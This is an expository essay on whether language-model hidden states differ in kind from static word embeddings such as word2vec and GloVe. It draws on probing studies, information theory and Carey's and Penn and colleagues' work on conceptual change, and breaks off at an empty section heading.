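# When Do Two Learned Representations Differ in Kind Rather Than in Degree?

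## What are word embeddings and language-model hidden states, and why compare them?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word in a computer program. The list can be treated as a vector, the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Training algorithms choose the numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. For example, *boat* is close to *ship* and far from *cabbage*. These algorithms rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea from 1950s linguistics that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings.

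The best-known word embedding methods are word2vec (2013), its later relative fastText, and GloVe (2014). They give each word a *static embedding*, a single vector that stays the same in every sentence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute new vectors for each text, so the vector at a given word depends on the words around it. These vectors are called *hidden states*. Both kinds of vector come from training on large amounts of text, and both place similar words near each other. Researchers disagree about whether hidden states are static embeddings with more data behind them and a correction for context, or whether they hold information that no fixed vector per word could hold.

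### How word2vec learns a vector

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec that most later work uses. The program moves through a large body of text (a corpus) one word at a time. It uses each word to try to predict the neighbouring words within a few positions on either side.

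Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. To score a pair, the program multiplies the middle word's vector by the neighbour's vector entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product). Turning scores into probabilities would mean scoring every word in the vocabulary at every step, and vocabularies run from a hundred thousand words to ten million. Negative sampling avoids this by using a simpler task, telling real pairs from fake ones. For each real pair, the program draws *k* fake neighbours at random, 5 to 20 for a small corpus and 2 to 5 for a large one. It then adjusts the vectors so that real pairs score higher and fake pairs lower.

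Training involves nothing else, and it takes so little computation that one machine could process more than 100 billion words in a day. Adding and subtracting the vectors turned out to solve simple analogies. Mikolov and colleagues noted that the vectors ignore word order, and that the meanings of "Canada" and "Air" do not combine to give the meaning of "Air Canada". Their remedy was to treat common phrases as single words.

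### The table behind the vectors

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure converges on. Imagine a table with a row for every word, a column for every possible neighbour, and in each cell a number for how strongly the two go together. A standard choice for that number is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

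Here #(*w*,*c*) counts how often word *w* occurs with neighbour *c*, #(*w*) and #(*c*) count how often each occurs in total, and |*D*| is the total number of pairs. Suppose a small corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs, with *river* as the word in 1,000 of them and *bank* as the neighbour in 2,000. If the two were unrelated, we would expect them to occur together twice (1,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If they actually occur together 40 times, that is 20 times the chance rate, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. The PMI would be zero if they occurred together twice, and about −0.7 if they did so once.

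Now consider what word2vec does with the same pair when *k* is 5. It meets 40 real examples of *river* with *bank* and, on average, 5 × 2 = 10 fake ones. Levy and Goldberg wrote the training objective for a single pair, set its derivative to zero, and found that the best dot product is the logarithm of the first number over the second: log(40/10), or about 1.4. In general,

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

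So a program that appears to be learning to predict is also splitting a table of co-occurrence statistics into two thinner tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors. (The real software draws its fake neighbours from a slightly flattened frequency distribution, which changes the formula a little.)

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every cell, and in practice they never do. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full table has about 36 billion cells, while 500-dimensional vectors for all the words and neighbours contain about 190 million numbers. Word2vec therefore has to compress the table, and its objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg compressed a similar table with a textbook method that weights all cells equally, the results were at least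 as good on word similarity but worse on analogies. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of word2vec exactly. This approximation keeps the strongest patterns in the table (its top eigenvectors) and learns them one after another during training. On Wikipedia, each of the leading patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic.

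*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) counts all the co-occurrences in a corpus, then fits word vectors to those counts. The dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, should approximate the logarithm of their co-occurrence count as closely as possible. Pairs that never occur together have no weight in the fit, and the weight of other pairs rises with their count until the count reaches 100. *GloVe* uses logarithms because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and ratios distinguish meaning better than raw frequencies. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* was about one-twelfth as likely. The ratio was close to one for *water*, which is related to both, and for *fashion*, which is related to neither.

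The two methods do much the same thing. *Why So Down?* (2019) notes that GloVe's per-word constants closely follow word frequency. PMI mostly just removes the effect of word frequency from a co-occurrence count. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) concludes that GloVe, too, essentially factorises a PMI table. We can therefore describe one side of the comparison unusually exactly, because everything a static embedding of this type has learned comes from counts of word pairs.

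### One word on its way through a language model

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example sentence "The swimmer sat on the river bank." Word2vec has a single vector for *bank*, which blends the financial and riverside senses, so it would use the same vector in a sentence about withdrawing money.

A transformer starts out no differently. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table of fixed vectors. The entry for *bank* is its *token embedding*. In the notation of *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text, and the sum is the hidden state at layer 0. (Some newer designs bring position in later, during attention.)

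The first layer then changes that vector in two steps, starting with attention. For each token, the model computes a set of weights over the tokens available to it, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the token's own vector. The weights depend on the vectors, so *river* can contribute much more to *bank* than *the* does. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. A small neural network then processes each position separately and adds its own adjustment, which gives the hidden state at layer 1. Each later layer repeats both steps with its own learned parameters. RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. By the middle layers, the vector at *bank* reflects *river* and *swimmer* as well as *bank*.

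Which neighbouring words can affect a token's hidden states depends on the type of model. BERT and similar models use the words on both sides, while GPT-type models, which generate text from left to right, use only the earlier ones. Given "I need to go to the bank to withdraw some money", a GPT-type model computes its hidden states at *bank* without using *withdraw* or *money*. Only the states from *money* onward can combine all three words.

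A phrase like "the model's representation of *bank*" is therefore incomplete until one names a layer and a text. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) defines it as the hidden state at the word's position in a given context, averaged over the word's pieces if it has several. The paper uses 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words, so each word has 100 vectors, where word2vec has one. A word's vectors can vary widely between contexts. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a 2019 finding by Kawin Ethayarajh that a static embedding explains less than 5 per cent of the variance in BERT's contextual vectors. We can't tell from this figure how much of the remaining variance concerns meaning and how much is due to position in the sentence or noise.

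### The static table inside every language model

A language model contains fixed word vectors of its own, stored in the lookup table at its input. In Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B, this table has 50,688 rows. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, point out that a standard transformer derives everything afterwards from these rows. Studies of context sometimes leave out layer 0 because its vectors are fixed, as *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does.

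The embedding table holds a good deal of meaning before any layer has run, so its rows are not mere labels. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted RoBERTa-base's 50,265 token embeddings into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 clusters of word fragments, symbols and other miscellaneous items. Of the remaining 126, 67 clearly went together by meaning, including clusters for clothing, time zones, smells and Halloween figures. The two researchers made these judgements themselves, but a statistical check against human word ratings supported them. In 60 clusters, the mix of concrete and abstract words was far from what a random draw would give.

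A language model's embedding table differs from GloVe, though, because training adjusts it together with all the layers above it to predict the next word or a missing one, and nothing requires the dot product of two rows to match a PMI value. As one consequence, Papadimitriou and Prince found that Pythia's token embeddings agree well with human ratings of similarity (*car* and *truck*, a correlation of 0.56) but poorly with ratings of mere relatedness (*car* and *road*, 0.21). GloVe's correlations are much closer together, at 0.59 and 0.50. Some of the difference between old and new vectors therefore appears before the model processes any context.

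### What a probe can and cannot show

Most evidence about the contents of hidden states comes from *probes*, which are simple, usually linear models that predict some property from a vector. To build a probe for latitude, a researcher feeds thousands of place names to a language model, records the hidden state at the last token of each name, and finds the weighted sum of the vector's entries that best matches the true latitudes. The researcher then tests the probe on places that weren't used to fit it. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

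In *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), a probe of this type on Llama-2-7B reaches 0.88 for both latitude and longitude. This shows that a weighted sum can extract information about location from the hidden states, but not that the network's layers put it there. As a *static baseline*, Barenholtz ran the same probe on averaged GloVe and word2vec vectors of the same names and got 0.47 to 0.57. The model's own token embeddings, before any layer, scored 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Roughly half the variation in coordinates was therefore available from fixed vectors, which leaves the gap between that and 0.88 to explain.

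A probe can also succeed by relying on something that is only correlated with the target, such as the country a place is in. Longer vectors give a probe more to work with, and Llama-2's have 4,096 entries against 300 for the static ones, although reducing them to 300 dimensions lowered R² by only one or two hundredths here. If a linear probe fails, a more flexible one might still succeed. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. To test that, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change the hidden state while the model is running and observe whether the output changes to match.

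### Elaboration or novelty

One side of the dispute holds that language models build on structure that word embeddings already had. Its best evidence is that striking patterns in hidden states have repeatedly been found in word embeddings too. For example, language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) find the same circle in word embeddings and derive its shape from how often pairs of months occur together, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. On their account, it is natural that pair statistics still shape a large model's representations, to which the model adds contextual computation.

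Other researchers argue that language models represent things of a new sort. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose place names Barenholtz reused, asked in 2024 whether models learn superficial statistics or "more coherent and grounded representations", and reported evidence for the second. Hu and colleagues argue that context moves each word in its own direction, so a concept in a language model is not a fixed point. They also argue that what models share cannot be reduced to co-occurrence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) goes further, claiming that static embeddings cannot meaningfully represent truthfulness or bias. It supports this with examples, such as the *bad* in "not too bad", rather than an experiment.

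The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack models of the world, and allows that their lead over the baseline could reflect richer word associations or "something of a different kind". Hu and colleagues find that context shifts a word's representation less if the word has many close neighbours in word2vec, so the shift is related to the geometry of those older embeddings. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what "statistics" means. A model trained only on text has learned whatever it knows from the statistics of text in some broad sense. Word2vec and GloVe learned only from counts of word pairs, and it is far from clear how much the broad sense includes beyond those counts.

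Several things might make hidden states different in kind from word embeddings. They might carry information that no fixed vector per word contains, such as which box currently holds the key in a story. They might support ways of combining meanings that adding and averaging vectors cannot reproduce. The vectors might form shapes and distances that co-occurrence statistics do not produce. Or hidden states might have structure that appears only in larger models.

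## What does it mean for one representation to differ in kind from another?

The phrase "different in kind" has no settled meaning in machine learning, but psychologists have long argued over it. Some ask whether young children's concepts differ in kind from adults', and others, following Darwin, ask whether animal minds differ in kind from human minds. Both debates have produced criteria specific enough for an experiment to count against them, as well as an objection that applies more strongly to language models than to children.

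### How children come to count

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that children sometimes replace one system of concepts with a qualitatively different one. The new system may have greater expressive power, meaning that it can represent things the old one could not. Or the two systems may be incommensurable, meaning that the beliefs of either one cannot be stated in the concepts of the other.

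Counting is the clearest case of greater expressive power. On Carey's account, children have several ways of handling quantity before they understand number words. They can keep a separate mental marker for each object in view, which is exact but works only up to three or four objects. They can also estimate the size of a larger collection, much as people judge loudness or length. How well they can tell two collections apart this way depends on the ratio of their sizes, so 10 is easy to tell from 20 but not from 11. Language also gives them the distinction between "a" and "some", and certain languages have special forms for two or three things.

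None of these can express "plus one". The object markers include no symbol for number. The estimates include no representation of exactly one, so they cannot represent 11 as one more than 10. If practice sharpened the estimates until a child could tell 10 from 11, the child would still be unable to tell 100 from 101. A child who understands counting knows that each number word stands for one more than the word before it, and this rule works for the whole list.

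Carey asks for three kinds of evidence in addition to this logical point. The new system should be hard to learn, children should at first misread it in terms of the old one, and a child who passes or fails one test should do the same on many others.

Counting is hard to learn. Middle-class American children can recite the number words and point along a row of objects shortly after their second birthday, but they take another one and a half to two years to understand what counting is for. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* describes a typical scene in which a two-and-a-half-year-old counts three crackers correctly, then hands her father all three when he asks for two. Children first learn what "one" means, then "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and sometimes "four". After that, they understand the rest of the number words they can recite all at once.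 Fractions cause similar trouble much later, because they break the rule that every number has a next number. According to Carey, half of the college-bound students who take the SAT, an American admissions test, do not understand fractions and decimals.

Children misread the number words they have not yet worked out. A child who knows only what "one" means treats "two" and "five" alike, as if both meant "some".

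The evidence on consistency is more mixed. Carey reports that children who can fetch a requested number of objects can also estimate set sizes and say what number results from adding one object, while children who fail one of these tasks fail the others. *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* tested children who knew only the first few number words and asked them to recognise a set instead of producing one. As a group, they identified numbers beyond those they were thought to know more often than chance, although those who knew only "one" seemed to struggle with three and four. Children apparently understand the later number words approximately before they understand them exactly, and an easier test can detect this.

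A failure may also come from the test. Animals that learn number labels do not speed up on the later ones as children do, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. But one of those animals was Alex, a parrot who had to pronounce each label, and his progress may have been slow because the sounds were hard to make. Similarly, when a linear probe fails on a hidden state, the cause may be the probe rather than the representation.

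### When neither system can state the other's beliefs

Carey's main example of incommensurability is weight. Many children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. In Carey's view, they have a single concept, roughly "heaviness", where adults have weight and density, so they are not simply misinformed about Styrofoam. Two identical blocks together weigh twice as much as one, but they are no denser. A concept that combines weight and density makes no sense to an adult, and a child who has only that concept cannot state what the adult believes. Learning the difference also means regrouping other things, so that solid objects, liquids and air all come to count as matter.

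Incommensurability is harder to turn into a test for vectors than expressive power is. In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, the philosophers Clatterbuck and Gentry define it geometrically, treating each thing as a point in a space and each natural concept as a convex region, where every point on a straight line between two members is also a member. Two systems are incommensurable if the convex regions of one are not convex in the other. For example, if a learner arranges animals by appearance, whales end up among the fish and the mammals do not form a convex region. Learning the word "mammal" can lead the learner to add a dimension that separates the mammals from the fish.

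One could look for the same thing in language models by checking whether a flat boundary can separate a group of words from the rest among hidden states, when the group is scattered among static embeddings. But high dimensions make this test too easy to pass. In a space with *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can divide *d* + 1 points in any way, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. With Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, a boundary could separate almost any selection from a list of 4,000 words. The result would be informative only if the same boundary also sorted words that the researchers had not used to draw it.

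### Darwin's mistake

Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and other animals was "one of degree and not of kind". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that he was wrong. They accept that many animals perceive relations between things, remember particular events and combine representations flexibly. But they hold that only humans reason about relations between relations, or about a role separately from whatever fills it. For instance, people can think about lovers or tools in general, even though the members of each category share no set of visible features.

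Their case depends on reinterpreting experiments that seemed to show the opposite, especially same-different tasks. In these, an animal sees a display of items and learns to respond one way if they are all alike and another way if they differ. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have all passed, which can be taken as evidence that they have an abstract concept of sameness.

Penn and colleagues concluded that an animal could pass the test without any idea of "same". It would need only a rough sense of how varied the display looks and a rule to respond one way when the variety is low and another way when it is high.

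The two explanations make different predictions about the number of items. Two different icons are just as "different" as sixteen, so an animal with the concept should cope with either. Variety, on the other hand, drops sharply. A standard measure of it is entropy, which for *n* items that are all different is

$$H=\log_2 n$$

Sixteen different icons therefore have an entropy of 4, and two different icons have an entropy of 1. Identical icons have an entropy of 0, however many there are, so cutting the display from sixteen icons to two reduces the difference in entropy between "same" and "different" displays by three-quarters.

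Pigeons and baboons find the task much easier with sixteen icons than with two. The most telling result that Penn and colleagues cite is from a 2001 experiment by Fagot and colleagues, in which two baboons and two people learned a harder version. They had to match a sample display to another display that was also all alike or all different. All four succeeded with sixteen icons. When the experimenters reduced the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before, and so did the baboons when the icons were the same. When the icons were different, the baboons fell to chance. Two animals is a very small sample, but the entropy explanation predicts a failure limited to the different icons, and a general loss of concentration would not produce it.

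The contrast with people is partial, because their answers also shift somewhat with the amount of variety, although most people treat any variety at all as "different". Apes have also passed the harder version with only two icons. Penn and colleagues reply that no animal has shown that it connects sameness in one task with sameness in another. In one study, baboons had already learned to judge whether objects looked alike and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 further trials to judge whether two objects belonged to the same group.

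The method also works well for language models. Before concluding that a system has learned an abstraction, researchers look for the simplest quantity that would produce the same score, then change the test so that the two explanations predict different scores. A static baseline covers only the first step.

### A difference in kind made of degrees

Penn and colleagues write that the discontinuity between human and animal minds largely results from a "substantial difference in degree". They compare both kinds of mind with a physical symbol system, an idealised machine that builds complex representations out of separate symbols according to rules. Such a system keeps the relation "loves" distinct from the people involved, so if it can represent "John loves Mary" it can also represent "Mary loves John". No brain works exactly like this, but human minds come close in many respects. Animal minds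 come much less close, and in some respects not close at all.

In a footnote, they even grant that all differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree. Evolution took small steps, and we see a gap because the intermediate creatures have died out. Their claim is therefore about what living species can do, and is compatible with a continuous history. But it doesn't specify how large a difference in degree must be to count as one in kind.

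The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raised a different worry in a published reply. Penn and colleagues explain the human ability to reason about abstract relations by saying that humans have representations of abstract relations, which seems to Bermúdez to just restate the ability. In *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin’s-Mistake Debate*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2019) propose a formal definition of continuity and conclude that, under it, Penn and colleagues are right. That can settle the matter only for people who accept the definition, but it at least shifts the disagreement to how continuity should be defined, which is what the debate should be about.

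### The translation objection

Carey proposes that children acquire concepts they could not previously express through a process called bootstrapping. The child first memorises the number words as a meaningless string, like the alphabet. Separately, the child learns to match "one", "two" and "three" to sets of the right size. At some point the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set, and extends this to every word on the list.

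In Carey's account, bootstrapping computes new concepts from ones the child already has. Rips and Hespos (2011), in *Rebooting the bootstrap argument*, object that this computation is a function from the old concepts to the new, and that it is not obvious why it does not count as a translation between them. The more carefully Carey explains the steps, they argue, the weaker the case for discontinuity becomes. They would keep the computation and give up the claim that the two systems are incommensurable.

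Clatterbuck and Gentry discuss a related objection by the philosopher Georges Rey, that a child who notices the "one more" pattern must already have the concept of "one more". Jacob Beck answers that the child can follow a procedure that adds one object at a time without representing what the procedure does. Similarly, a language model's weights may carry out an operation that no hidden state represents.

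Carey replied in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (also 2011) that Rips and Hespos were stretching the word "translation". To translate is to restate something in a language one already has, as when an English speaker turns "Je suis heureux" into "I am happy". A child who has not yet learned to count has no words or concepts in which to restate "eleven is one more than ten". Bootstrapping builds the language that will later let the child say it.

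This seems right, but it depends on what we count as part of the language the child already has. *The compositional nature of number concepts* describes Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman's formal model of the same transition. Their simulated learner starts with basic operations from arithmetic and logic, much like the built-in commands of a programming language. For that learner, understanding counting means finding the right combination of these operations. It doesn't need the leap Carey describes, because the modellers gave it more to start with.

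With language models the objection gets sharper. Nobody can write down the function that takes a child from one set of concepts to the next, but for a language model anyone with the weights can. In a GPT-type model, the hidden state at position *i* and layer *l* is

$$h_i^{(l)}=F_l\big(e(t_1),\ldots,e(t_i)\big)$$

where *e*(*t*) is the fixed token embedding of token *t*, and *F* stands for all the arithmetic in the layers up to *l*, including the treatment of position. Training fixes *F* once and for all. Every hidden state therefore follows from a list of fixed vectors by a known recipe, and a sceptic could say that hidden states are just static vectors after some processing.

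Carey's reply still applies, since the recipe is not in the table of fixed vectors. But the objection shows that "different in kind" has no meaning until we specify what counts as reading a representation. If any computation is allowed, a program could identify the words in a sentence from their GloVe vectors and run Llama-2 on them, so GloVe would count as able to do everything Llama-2 can. Limiting the program to one vector is no more useful. If it can read only the vector for *bank*, it cannot recover the previous word, so static embeddings fail a test they would pass if the program could also read the vector before it.

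### Working definitions of degree and kind

The working definitions below are for comparing static embeddings with hidden states. They are not standard in machine learning, and neither Carey nor Penn and colleagues use them.

Two representations differ *in degree* if the gap between them closes when the older method gets more data, more dimensions or more training, and *in kind* if the gap remains at any scale for a stated set of allowed readouts. A readout is any procedure that extracts an answer from the vectors, such as a linear probe.

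The definitions mention scaling because of the counting example, in which sharper estimates never produce a rule for "plus one". The restriction on readouts is needed because of Rips and Hespos's point: without it, the GloVe-plus-Llama-2 program would close every gap. As in Penn and colleagues' work, the definitions concern what a system can do, not how it came about. Language models might acquire an ability gradually as they grow and still differ in kind from word2vec, so whether abilities appear suddenly with scale is a separate question.

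Much of Carey's evidence has no direct counterpart with these models. Word2vec does not develop into a language model, so there is no learner whose slow progress or misreadings we could observe. We can still check for consistency: if a model's hidden states represent which box holds the key, probes trained on differently worded stories should agree with each other and with the results of a causal intervention.

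A testable criterion has to specify the property in question, the readouts allowed and the resources the older method may use. The claim "hidden states capture geography" specifies none of these, so no result could refute it. A testable version is that no static embedding, whatever its corpus and number of dimensions, will let a linear probe on averaged word vectors predict latitude as well as Barenholtz's probe on Llama-2. This may well be false, since nothing prevents a fixed vector from storing a city's latitude. Barenholtz's static baselines fell well short, but that comparison alone can't show whether the difference is one of degree or of kind. Someone would have to train larger static embeddings and see whether the gap closes.

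The limit on resources matters as much as the limit on readouts. If word2vec could give every sentence its own vector, as it does for some common phrases, its table could in principle store any fact about any text. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten words, and no corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A fair comparison therefore has to limit word2vec to vectors for words and common phrases.

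No experiment can scale a method without limit, so claims of a difference in kind need some other support. The strongest support is a proof that no set of fixed vectors would work with the allowed readouts. Without such a proof, researchers can show that the older method's scores level off as it grows, although those scores may later start to rise again.

### One task, two verdicts

A small version of the same-different task shows how much the readouts matter. Each text describes two cards, each of them red or blue, such as "The first card is red and the second is blue." The task is to predict whether the colours match. The older method gives a linear probe its fixed vectors for both colour words, in order.

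Whatever the vectors contain, a linear probe on them gives one score to the first colour and another to the second, adds the two, and answers "match" if the total exceeds some threshold *t*. Let *a* be the score for a colour on the first card and *b* the score for a colour on the second. To be right every time, the probe needs

$$a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{red}}>t,\qquad a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{blue}}>t$$

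$$a_{\text{red}}+b_{\text{blue}}<t,\qquad a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{red}}<t$$

Adding the two conditions in the first line shows that the four scores must sum to more than 2*t*, while adding the two in the second line shows that the same scores must sum to less than 2*t*. No probe can satisfy both, regardless of the amount of data or number of dimensions. A transformer can avoid this limit because attention multiplies vectors together, so its output can depend on a combination of words. If a model computes the match while processing the text, and a linear probe recovers the answer from its hidden states, then hidden states differ in kind from static embeddings on this task.

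If the readout can also multiply, it can take the dot product of the two colour vectors after scaling them to the same length. The dot product is highest when the two vectors are identical, so a threshold separates matching cards from mismatched ones. Word2vec then gets every case right without any change to its vectors, and the difference in kind disappears.

Clatterbuck and Gentry discuss the general form of this puzzle, known as XOR, in which no straight line can separate two groups of points without an added coordinate calculated from the existing ones. They concede that there may be no mathematical difference between adding the coordinate and applying a more complicated rule to the original space. But they argue that the choice affects later learning, which builds on whatever features the space already has. This is a good reason to give linear readouts special weight in a transformer.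 Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, so later layers can directly use a match stored along a single direction, but not one that a readout has to compute by multiplying entries.

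## What do context and syntax add that fixed word vectors lack?

The word *love* is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". Word2vec has one vector for *love*, which can't distinguish the two uses, while a language model's hidden states at *love* differ between them. The information added by context is therefore the most obvious candidate for a difference in kind. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), the source of both example sentences, proves that a fixed vector can never carry more of this information than the hidden states do. The proof is short, but it settles very little about whether the two representations differ in kind.

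### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues measure what a vector reveals in bits. Let *T* be a property of a word in its sentence, such as its part of speech, and let *R* be the hidden state at that word. The mutual information between them is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

where *H*(*T*) is our average uncertainty about the property before we see the hidden state, and *H*(*T*|*R*) is our average uncertainty afterwards. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what any calculation can do with *R*: its output never carries more information about *T* than *R* did.

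Suppose that no two hidden states are ever exactly equal. Each one then belongs to a single word in a single sentence, so some function, however complicated, leads from it back to the word *W*. A second function looks up that word's static embedding, *e*(*W*). Both steps are calculations on *R*, so

$$I(T;R)\;\geq\; I(T;W)\;\geq\; I(T;e(W))$$

A static embedding therefore cannot hold more information than the hidden state does about any property of a word in its sentence, regardless of the embedding's training corpus or number of dimensions.

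The argument doesn't require the model to have learned anything. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that a unique whole number for each sentence would carry as much mutual information about any property as BERT's representation of the sentence. The hidden states' advantage also disappears when we compare whole sequences of vectors instead of single ones. If no two words share a vector, the static embeddings of a sentence, taken in order, identify the sentence, and BERT's hidden states cannot hold more information than the sentence they came from.

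### Different texts, different states

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts never end in the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this holds with probability one for GPT-type models that have smooth components, start from random weights and train for any finite number of steps. A model with this property is called *injective*.

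The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. A function built from these smooth components is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different final states. If their last tokens differ, the layers can be switched off so that the last token's vector passes through unchanged. If they differ earlier, an attention head can be set to attend to the first position where they do. Training cannot undo this, because a step of gradient descent does not map any region of weights with positive volume into the zero-volume set.

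Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same final state. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers a text exactly from the hidden states of one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the matching state, then does the same for each later position. Computers round numbers, so two texts could still share a state in practice, but *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no such collisions in Llama-3 or Qwen models, either at full precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, it found a modest number, mostly in deeper layers.

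In a GPT-type model, the hidden state at a word depends only on the text up to and including that word, so it identifies only that part of the text. The word can still be recovered from it, which is all the inequality requires.

The theorem strengthens Pimentel and colleagues' argument but also makes it less interesting. The theorem holds for random weights, before the model has seen any text, so unique hidden states cannot be evidence of anything the model learned. A criterion based only on whether hidden states contain more information therefore cannot distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

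### Counting only the information a probe can use

An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because mutual information does not account for the work needed to break the cipher. Hewitt and colleagues use this example to argue that probing should measure something other than mutual information. The plain text is more useful because it needs no decryption, and a language model may similarly make the information in a sentence easier to use.

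They build on a 2020 theory of *usable information*, which counts only what a stated class of probes can extract. Uncertainty then becomes the lowest average penalty that any probe in the class can reach, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the right answer. To find out what a hidden state *R* adds to a baseline *B*, such as the word's static embedding, they calculate

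$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)$$

where *Y* is the property and 𝒱 is the class of allowed probes. In practice this means training two probes. One reads the baseline followed by a row of zeros, the other reads the baseline followed by the hidden state, and the difference between their penalties is the usable information that the hidden state adds. Hewitt and colleagues call the method *conditional probing*.

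Take a text in which *bank* is equally likely to mean a riverside or a financial institution. The static embedding is the same every time, so the best a probe can do with it is to give each sense a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose that a probe with access to the hidden state as well picks the right sense 97 per cent of the time, and reports 97 per cent confidence each time. The remaining uncertainty is

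$$-0.97\log_2 0.97-0.03\log_2 0.03\approx 0.19$$

so context has added about 0.81 bits. The confidence matters as well as the accuracy. If the same probe reported 99.9 per cent confidence every time, its rare mistakes would cost it more, and 0.30 bits would remain.

If a probe reads only the static vector at *bank*, no corpus and no number of dimensions can remove that 1 bit of uncertainty about the word's sense, so this is a provable difference in kind. The difference holds only under this restriction, because a probe that also reads the fixed vectors of neighbours such as *river* or *withdraw* can often determine the sense.

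Conditional probing also detects information that the more common practice of subtracting one probe's score from the other's can miss. Suppose a text contains only nouns and verbs. Nine words in ten are unambiguous, split equally between the two, and the tenth is equally likely to be either. Knowing the word leaves an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech. A representation that gives the right answer for the ambiguous words and no information about the rest leaves 0.9 bits, so subtraction puts it 0.8 bits behind the baseline of the word alone. Together, the word and the representation leave no uncertainty, so conditional probing measures the 0.1 bits that the representation adds.

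### Parts of speech and grammatical roles

Hewitt and colleagues tried conditional probing on RoBERTa and on ELMo, a 2018 model that reads sentences with recurrent networks instead of attention. They used linear probes, with each model's own fixed word vectors as the baseline. Earlier work had found that ELMo's second contextual layer held less information about parts of speech than its first. Simple subtraction gave the same pattern, with 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was in information the fixed vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, which has more layers, part-of-speech information similarly seemed to fade towards the top of the network, but the portion that came from context lasted much longer.

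In ELMo, context added about a fifth of a bit of information on parts of speech and about one bit on grammatical roles, such as subject or object.

Pimentel and colleagues found a similar contrast with more flexible probes, comparing a multilingual version of BERT with fastText in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, fastText reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT reduced it to 0.23. But BERT did better in only five languages and slightly worse in the other six. The inequality rules out a worse result in principle, so the probes must have missed information that was there, probably for lack of training data. On grammatical relations, for which the probes read the vectors of both words in the relation, BERT did better in every language. Its lead was largest in English, at 0.55 bits out of 4.48.

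Most English words have one usual part of speech, which a fixed vector can store, whereas a word's role changes from sentence to sentence. Experiments that use parts of speech to show what context adds will therefore find a small effect, even in a model that handles context very well.

### How much of a word's vector stays the same

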